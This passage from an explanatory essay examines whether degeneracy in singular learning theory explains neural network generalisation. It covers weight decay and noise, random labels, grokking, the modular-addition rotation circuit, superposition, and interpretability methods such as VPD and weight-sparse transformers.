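As the tolerance approaches zero, the sampler's share approaches 100 per cent, while gradient descent's share stays the same. Plain gradient descent therefore reaches a degenerate solution here, but has no tendency to find the most degenerate one.

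### Noise, weight decay and small starting weights

Small changes to the training method can create an otherwise absent tendency toward degenerate solutions. With any amount of weight decay, the two parameters in the example move along the arm to the centre, because the loss is the same everywhere on the arm and the penalty is lowest at the centre.

Noise can have the same effect. Suppose the labels are zero on average but contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1, and each step uses a new label and a step size of 0.01. Near the arm w₂ = 0, the errors make w₂ fluctuate around zero with a variance of about 0.01. On average, these fluctuations shrink w₁ by about 0.02 per cent per step. After 5,000 steps, w₁ has lost about 63 per cent of its size, although the loss contains no penalty on weights.

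The noise in ordinary training comes from computing gradients on small batches. With a squared loss, it disappears once the network fits every example exactly, so it can have this effect only while some errors remain. This noise may explain why smaller batches and higher learning rates gave lower λ̂ in the ResNet18 experiments, although lower curvature could also explain this.

Deep linear networks whose weights start near zero learn strong directions before weak ones, so they can stop at the lowest rank that fits the data. Murfet points out that this matches the Bayesian picture, in which the learner accepts a more complex solution only once the data justify it, but he calls it a big leap to assume the same of ordinary networks.

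Nobody has yet connected the two accounts, even for linear networks, and *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, lists this as an open problem. A linear network stays for a while near a saddle between learning one direction and the next. A saddle is a point where the loss is flat to first order but falls in some directions. The usual definition of λ doesn't work there, because nearby settings have lower loss and their volume doesn't shrink to zero as the tolerance does.

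Weight decay, noise and small starting weights can all lead to degenerate solutions, even if training doesn't sample solutions in proportion to their volume in parameter space. Finding that a trained network is degenerate therefore doesn't confirm that training samples by volume. A direct test would have to compare how often training reaches different solutions with how much volume they occupy.

### What random labels take away

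If the data cause a network's small effective size, removing the rule behind the data should increase that size. In 2017, Zhang and others removed the rule by replacing the training labels with random ones. As Levine recounts, large networks still reached zero training error. A two-layer network with only 2n + k parameters can fit any labels for n points with k coordinates each.

A simple construction achieves this with n ReLU units. The network first combines each point's k coordinates into a single number that differs for every point, which puts the points on a line. Each unit has its kink just before one of the points. Each outgoing weight sets the change in slope at its unit's kink, so choosing the weights from left to right can make the graph pass through each label in turn.

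Parameter count and training error are therefore the same whether or not the labels follow a rule. No method can beat guessing on new data when the labels are random, so neither quantity can explain why a network trained on real labels does well on new examples.

Description length, by contrast, distinguishes the two cases. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits, so a network that reproduces them all needs a description of at least about that length. In the simple generalisation bound for compressed networks, this length gives a term of 1.07, which makes the bound vacuous, as it should be for random labels. A network that reproduces labels that follow a rule may need a much shorter description.

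The learning coefficient λ can also differ. Suppose the labels are n random real numbers and a network with smooth units, such as tanh, fits them exactly. Sard's theorem implies that, with probability 1, small parameter changes can alter all n outputs independently. The squared training loss therefore has n curved directions, and λ is n/2 at every perfect fit, whatever the architecture.

The network of 128 tanh units from the dispute over learning zero shows the contrast. With 100 inputs of different sizes and random labels, λ is 50 at every perfect fit. If the labels are all zero, the same network on the same inputs has settings where λ is at most 5.65. (Both values again describe the limit of very small tolerances. Class labels with the usual classification loss would need a separate argument, because that loss has no exact minimum.)

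Murfet and colleagues report a similar pattern in experiments with small ReLU and SiLU networks, where λ rose with the complexity of the function that generated the data.

Zero labels allow a low λ but don't guarantee it. At a typical setting where the outgoing weights are zero and the incoming ones are not small, λ is 50 for zero labels too. How close a network gets to the smallest effective size its data allow depends on the training method.

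### Which functions get the volume

A small effective size helps a network on new data only if the functions that achieve it resemble the ones that occur in the world. Skalse argues that singular learning theory gives no reason to expect this. The functions a Bayesian learner favors depend on its prior over the parameters and on which function each parameter setting computes, and the general theorems specify neither.

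His example is a model with 15 parameters that computes polynomials:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

The only data point is x = 1 with the answer 1, and both the constant function 1 and x⁴ fit it. Skalse argues that x⁴ has the lower λ, because more parameters can vary around it without changing the function, and that the learner would therefore prefer the more complicated solution.

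This is wrong for λ as the theory defines it. With one data point, the loss depends only on the sum of the five coefficients, and changing θ₁ always changes that sum. Every solution therefore has exactly one curved direction, and λ = 1/2. With enough data to determine all five coefficients, each adds 1/2, so λ is 5/2 for every polynomial.

The example nevertheless supports the wider criticism. If all parameters lie between −1 and 1, the constant term has an average size of 0.5 and the coefficient of x⁴ averages 0.03, so random settings mostly give polynomials with small high-order terms. If the parameters lie between −4 and 4, the averages are 2 and 32, and the x⁴ term dominates. The values of λ are the same in both cases, so they are not enough to determine which functions occupy most of the volume.

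Skalse's own explanation begins with the architecture, which he argues computes simple functions at far more parameter settings than complicated ones. He puts the probability that a random setting computes a function f at roughly 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f. If training resembles random sampling among the settings that fit the training data, it will usually find a simple function. He adds that changing the architecture generally affects how a network generalises much more than changing the optimiser does.

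In the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet said that the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, but is far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data. Skalse replied that the second point was exactly his criticism.

Other commenters defended a link between λ and simplicity in neural networks. One objected that the polynomial model has much the same symmetries at every setting, whereas a network gains free directions when its function is simple. For instance, if two neighbouring pieces of a ReLU network's graph lie on one straight line, the kink between them can move without changing the function. Another commenter pointed out that a four-unit network fitting data produced by a three-unit network has a spare unit, which lowers λ, but that it would need all four units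 if the data came from a four-unit network.

Skalse agreed that the polynomial model is artificial and that λ and simplicity are almost certainly correlated in neural networks, but he maintained that this correlation is an extra assumption that doesn't follow from the theorems. Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, suggested that Skalse's post could begin by explaining the difference between what people want from the theory and what the theory currently shows. He also argued that Skalse's alternative could count as part of the theory of singular models.

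A low λ for the right function guarantees a lower error, given by the λ/n formula, only for Bayesian averages, which hardly anyone uses with large networks. For a single network chosen because it fits the data best, Murfet and colleagues cite a result by Watanabe that the error is approximately C/n, where C is generally larger than λ if the model is degenerate. Without degeneracy, λ and C are both d/2.

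### Grokking as a case

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but does badly on new data for a long time before improving abruptly. Training accuracy stays the same during the improvement, so the training error can't explain it. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* that the network moves from a memorising solution with a high λ to a generalising one with a lower λ.

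They trained two-layer networks with the activation z² on modular addition. In the main experiment, the numbers ran from 0 to 52 and the network had 1,024 hidden units. Averaged over 100 random starts, λ̂ rose to a peak while the network memorised the training data, then fell as accuracy on new examples rose. λ̂ was estimated from the training data alone.

The experiment also addresses whether λ̂ merely reflects curvature. Until the end of the transition, λ̂ and the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues rose and fell together. After that, λ̂ continued to fall while the sum increased. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay was still simplifying the network while the directions it depended on became sharper.

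The long delay is a clear case of training departing from Bayesian sampling. On a fixed dataset, the Bayesian posterior doesn't change with time, so if it favours the generalising solution, it does so from the beginning. Yet the network spends most of its training away from that solution. Cullen and colleagues therefore use λ only to identify which solution is statistically preferable. They treat when the network reaches it as a matter of training dynamics, for which they don't offer a theory.

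A commenter on Skalse's post argued that sampling alone can't explain why networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorise when they could generalise. Skalse replied that the memorising solution also has some posterior probability, so it should appear occasionally. Settling this would require comparing how often training reaches that solution with its posterior probability.

The evidence for a fall in λ comes from the measurements, because the formulas in the paper don't establish that the generalising solution has the lower λ. For the main experiment, the formulas give a λ between about 2,780 and 27,136 for the memorising solution and 80,896 for a generic generalising solution. These results aren't directly comparable, because the memorising formula treats the hidden weights as frozen and so leaves out all the directions in which they could change. Cullen and colleagues point out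 that a special solution with fewer distinct units would have a lower λ. For λ to be below 27,136, the trained network could have at most 343 distinct units out of 1,024.

The measurements also suggest that the data alone do not determine a network's effective size. When Cullen and colleagues varied the number of hidden units on the same task, networks of every width eventually generalised, but the final λ̂ rose in proportion to the width. The wider networks did not simply contain the narrower network's solution plus some surplus units.

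## From few effective parameters to a small program

The networks Cullen and colleagues trained all learned the same one-line rule, which is to add the two numbers and keep the remainder, but λ̂ was higher in the wider networks. The number of effective parameters and the length of the program a network runs are therefore different quantities, and either can be small while the other is large.

### What counts as the program

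A network's program is a description of its computation that would let someone else reproduce the network's behaviour. Its length depends on the language. For addition modulo 113, the expression (a + b) % 113 takes about a dozen characters in Python, which has a symbol for remainders. A language that offers only lookup tables needs an entry for each of the 12,769 pairs of numbers, or about 87,000 bits in total. The lengths in two general-purpose languages differ by at most the length of a translator from one to the other. The translator's length is negligible compared with a description of a billion bits, but it can be far longer than a one-line program.

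Two different programs can also agree on all the available data. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) study transformers that learn to classify sequences of brackets. One algorithm checks that the brackets nest properly, and another only checks that there are as many opening as closing brackets. The sequence ")(" passes the second check and fails the first, but both algorithms classify the training data perfectly. Some models learn one and some the other, and Wang and Murfet changed the proportions by modifying the training data. Finding out which program a model runs requires testing it on new inputs or examining its internals.

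### The transformer that adds by rotating

The best-understood example is a small transformer trained on addition modulo 113, which Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. It has one layer, with token vectors of length 128, four attention heads and 512 ReLU units, which gives about 227,000 parameters. The network receives two numbers a and b and scores each possible answer c. It trained on 30 per cent of the pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through them it also answered the others correctly.

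The network performs addition as rotation. For a whole number k, called a frequency, let w = 2πk/113. If we map each number a to the angle wa, the numbers lie on a circle, and adding 113 returns to the same point. The computation has three steps.

1. The embedding, the matrix that turns each number into a vector, supplies the sines and cosines of wa and wb.
2. The attention heads and ReLU units multiply these to obtain

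   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

3. The output matrices combine the results with fixed sines and cosines of wc:

   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

The last expression reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder. The network computes this expression for five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. One frequency would be enough in principle, but the best wrong answer would then score 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. With five equally weighted frequencies, the correct answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

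Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting or replacing parts of the network.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 · 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 units with quadratic formulas in sines and cosines | 2.5 · 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only ten directions of the units' activity (a sine and a cosine per frequency) | 1.2 · 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the scores | 7.2 · 10⁻⁸ |
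| Keep only the sines and cosines of w(a+b) in the units' activity | 5.5 · 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |

Three of these changes lower the loss, by 50, 70 and 77 per cent, so the parts they remove were slightly harmful leftovers. The improvements are tiny in absolute terms. The comparison between keeping and removing the ten directions is stronger evidence, because without them the network does worse than random guessing, which gives a loss of 4.73.

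If the formula is already known to be a sum of five weighted cosines, the program takes about 102 bits to specify. Choosing five of the 56 possible frequencies takes about 22 bits, and the five weights take another 80 at 16 bits each. The sum of cosines accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. The network's own parameters take about 7 million bits at 32 bits each.

The number of effective parameters must be much larger than ten. The embedding stores a separate vector for each number, and nothing in the architecture ties the vector for 57 to the vector for 58. Moving a number's vector along any of the ten directions that the later layers use changes the answers to sums involving that number, so the embedding alone should have about 10 · 113 = 1,130 directions with curvature. Counting these directions can't reveal that a formula generates all the embedding's values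 along them from five whole numbers.

Other networks solve the same task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which one-layer networks without attention used all the available frequencies, one-layer transformers used far fewer, and changes to the training settings led to different circuits. These networks run the same program if the description is only "add and take the remainder", but not if it has to include the frequencies.

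### A short seed and a single parameter

Random-looking weights, such as weights copied from the digits of π, can have a short description even if none of them is free. Suppose a pseudorandom generator with a 64-bit seed sets all the weights of a tanh network with one hidden layer and a million parameters. The architecture, the generator's code and the seed reproduce every weight, so a few thousand bits might be enough to describe the network. But the network almost certainly has no free direction, so all one million parameters count as effective.

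Real training runs resemble this example more than one might expect. The weights of the modular addition transformer follow from a seed, a rule that generates the data and a training script. If the computation is exactly repeatable, a few pages of code reproduce all 227,000 weights. This is as true while the network merely memorises its training data as it is after the network has learned to add. The shortest description of the weights is therefore nearly the same length in both cases, apart from the few bits that specify when to stop training. (For a language model, this kind of description would have to include the training text, so it would be much longer.)

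The opposite extreme is a model with a single parameter, w:

f(x) = sin(wx)

Let a positive output mean "yes" and a negative one "no", and take n points at x = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. This model can fit any list of labels for these points. Set b_j to 0 if the label of the j-th point is "yes" and to 1 if it is "no", and choose

w = π · (1 + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + … + 2ⁿb_n)

At the j-th point, the terms after b_j add only full turns to the angle wx, so they have no effect. The term with b_j adds half a turn if the label is "no", which flips the sign. The remaining terms add up to less than half a turn, so they can't flip it back. For example, the labels yes, no, no, yes give w = 13π, and the outputs are 1, −0.71, −0.92 and 0.56.

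For a million labels, w needs about a million binary digits, but it is still one parameter, so λ can't exceed 1/2. The trick works only for suitable points. For example, no value of w gives the labels yes, yes, no, yes at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4.

Volume in parameter space does reflect the stored information. If w can lie anywhere between 0 and 2ⁿ⁺¹π, each list of labels corresponds to about 1/2ⁿ of this range, which takes n bits to specify. The learning coefficient does not count these bits because it describes how quickly the low-loss region shrinks as the tolerance falls, not how small the region was initially. Real networks are far from this extreme. Their parameters have limited precision, and in experiments language models have stored only a few bits per parameter.

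### More variables than units

A program's length also depends on how many variables it uses. With superposition, a layer can represent more variables than it has dimensions, because features can have overlapping directions.

Six on/off features can share two dimensions. Each feature has an arrow of length √2 in the plane, with 60 degrees between neighbours, and the sum of the arrows whose features are on represents the input. A feature's output is the inner product of this sum with the feature's arrow, minus 1, passed through a ReLU. If only one feature is on, its own inner product is 2, which gives an output of 1. Its neighbours have an inner product of 2·cos 60° = 1, which gives 0, and the other features have negative inner products, which also give 0, so all six outputs are correct. The same method works for a hundred features, but the arrows must be about 22 units long, so they amplify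 small errors in the representation.

The method fails when too many features are on. Suppose two features are on and their arrows are 120 degrees apart. Each has a total of 2 − 1 = 1 and an output of 0. The feature between them has a total of 1 + 1 = 2 and an output of 1, although it is off. Superposition therefore suits features that are rarely on at the same time.

In the toy model of superposition studied by Chen and colleagues, the learning coefficient is higher when the network represents more features. The hexagon has 17 effective parameters (2λ) and the pentagon, which ignores one feature, has 14, although both have a two-dimensional hidden layer. During ordinary training, the loss fell in sudden drops separated by plateaus, and λ̂ jumped with each drop. In this model, the number of effective parameters is a better guide to the number of variables than the number of hidden units is.

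Networks can also compute in superposition, with several circuits sharing the same units. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe a known construction that fits 64 circuits into layers 21 units wide, provided that only one circuit is active at a time. Each circuit is a matrix of rank one, but groups of eight circuits share their source or target units. If eight circuits share the same source vector v, their sum is

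u₁vᵀ + u₂vᵀ + … + u₈vᵀ = (u₁ + u₂ + … + u₈)vᵀ

which again has rank one. Measured by rank, eight separate circuits look like one.

Counting bits gives a limit on how much a layer can compute this way. Suppose there are 1,000 on/off features with fixed directions, and a layer has to detect when both features are on in each of 1,000 particular pairs. Specifying those pairs out of the 499,500 possible ones takes about 10,400 bits. If each weight holds four bits, the layer needs at least 2,600 weights. Two square weight matrices can hold that many if the layer is 37 units wide, whereas a layer with a separate unit for each pair needs 1,000 units. Fewer than 37 units would be too few, but the argument doesn't prove that 37 are enough. The minimum number of weights grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of pairs, while the lower bound on width grows only with the square root of that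 number.

### Splitting the weights into components

If many circuits share the same units, examining the units one by one won't separate the circuits. Parameter decomposition instead looks for circuits in the weights, by splitting the weights into components. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the components must add up to the network's original parameters, each should be as simple as possible, and as few as possible should be needed to reproduce the network's behaviour on any given input.

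Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues developed a successor called VPD. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices,

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

and allows more components than the matrix has rows or columns, to make room for superposition. A second network predicts how important each component is at each position in a text, on a scale from 0 to 1. Components with an importance of 0 should be removable there, wholly or partly and in any combination, without much effect on the output. VPD tests this with random combinations and with combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible.

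Removing all the unimportant components at once is too weak a test. A lookup table unrelated to how the network works could pass it, by having a separate component for each training text that reproduces the network's output on that text when all the others are removed. The lookup table fails the stricter test because its components interfere with one another when some of the unimportant ones remain.

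Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the table of token vectors. The decomposition used 9,972 components, of which an average of 205, or 2.1 per cent, mattered at any one position. Keeping only the components with nonzero importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. Many components have recognisable roles, and some attention components span several heads. The researchers also changed how the model predicts emoticons by editing a single component by hand.

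VPD shortens the description of which weights matter on a particular input, but its complete set of components is not a short description of the network. Each component takes 1,536 numbers in an attention matrix and 3,840 in a feed-forward matrix, so the 9,972 components take between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with about 28 million entries in the original matrices.

The components also fail when a search for harmful combinations runs long enough. Removing supposedly unimportant components changed the output by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320 steps. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues don't aim for complete robustness, because a search can always combine faint noise from many inactive circuits, but they can't yet say how much robustness is enough.

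When they announced the work on the LessWrong forum, in a post also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, report much worse results for VPD on a larger model. They decomposed one weight matrix of Gemma-2-2B and asked a language model to pick out which of five texts didn't activate the same component as the other four. It succeeded 20 per cent of the time with VPD's components, no better than chance, and 62 per cent of the time with components from their own method, ASPD.

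ASPD ties each component to a feature of the network's activations and trains the components to reproduce the matrix's own output instead of the whole network's final output. Adding the matrix's output as a training target improved VPD's results, which suggests that in deep models the final output is too far removed from the matrix to guide training well. But ASPD drops the requirement that unimportant components be removable in any combination, so its components may be easier to recognise without describing the computation more faithfully. Cao and colleagues were also comparing their own method with a rival, and they tested only one matrix per model.

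ASPD's descriptions are even longer in total. For one feed-forward matrix of GPT-2 small, it learns 24,576 components with 3,840 numbers each. Together, the components contain forty times as many numbers as the matrix has entries. On average, only 32 components are active at a time.

### Training with few weights

Another approach is to train a network so that its program is easier to find. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

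To measure how simple the resulting programs were, they devised 20 tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it with the activity of everything else held at its average. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same loss on Python code.

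The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark.

Another circuit detects whether a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this description that long lists would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full sparse model made these mistakes, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The correct prediction is good evidence for the description because the original task didn't test this behaviour.

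Enlarging the models without adding nonzero weights improved both their performance and their interpretability, so the models with more parameters had simpler circuits. The description of the model still gets slightly longer, because it has to state which weights are nonzero. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, this takes about 11 bits per nonzero weight.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, but that this isn't true of Pythia-70m, an ordinary model.

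These sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is also an unsolved problem. Interpreting each of the three circuits by hand took the researchers about a day, and they chose tasks that looked simple. A sparse model is also a different network, so its circuits don't show which program an existing dense model runs. Gao and colleagues have preliminary results from training sparse models alongside dense ones, with learned translations between their activations, but this approach depends on the accuracy of the translations.

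### Why a short program need not be readable

The shortest description may combine things that a reader would want to keep apart. In the construction with 64 circuits, minimising only the number of active components does not favour splitting a rank-one matrix into the eight circuits it contains. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in language models, where some components took part in two unrelated computations. They therefore added a penalty on components that are often active, which leads VPD towards a larger number of specialised components and so a longer but more readable description.

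A short program can also be hard to understand because of what happens when it runs. The script that trains the modular addition transformer specifies all its weights, but reading the script wouldn't reveal the five frequencies. Cryptographic hash functions are an extreme case. Their code fits on a page, and each line is simple, yet nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a given output.

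Even a program that is easy to follow can be hard to discover. The rotation algorithm needs only school trigonometry, but Nanda and colleagues report that extracting it took a great deal of manual work, even though the network had only one layer and one task. Removing all the degeneracy first might help, since Bushnaq and colleagues (2024) give some evidence that the parts of the resulting description would interact more sparsely. But if the description's length matches the effective parameter count, as they conjecture, the modular addition transformer would still have over a thousand numbers in the embedding alone, and someone would have to recognize them as sines and cosines.
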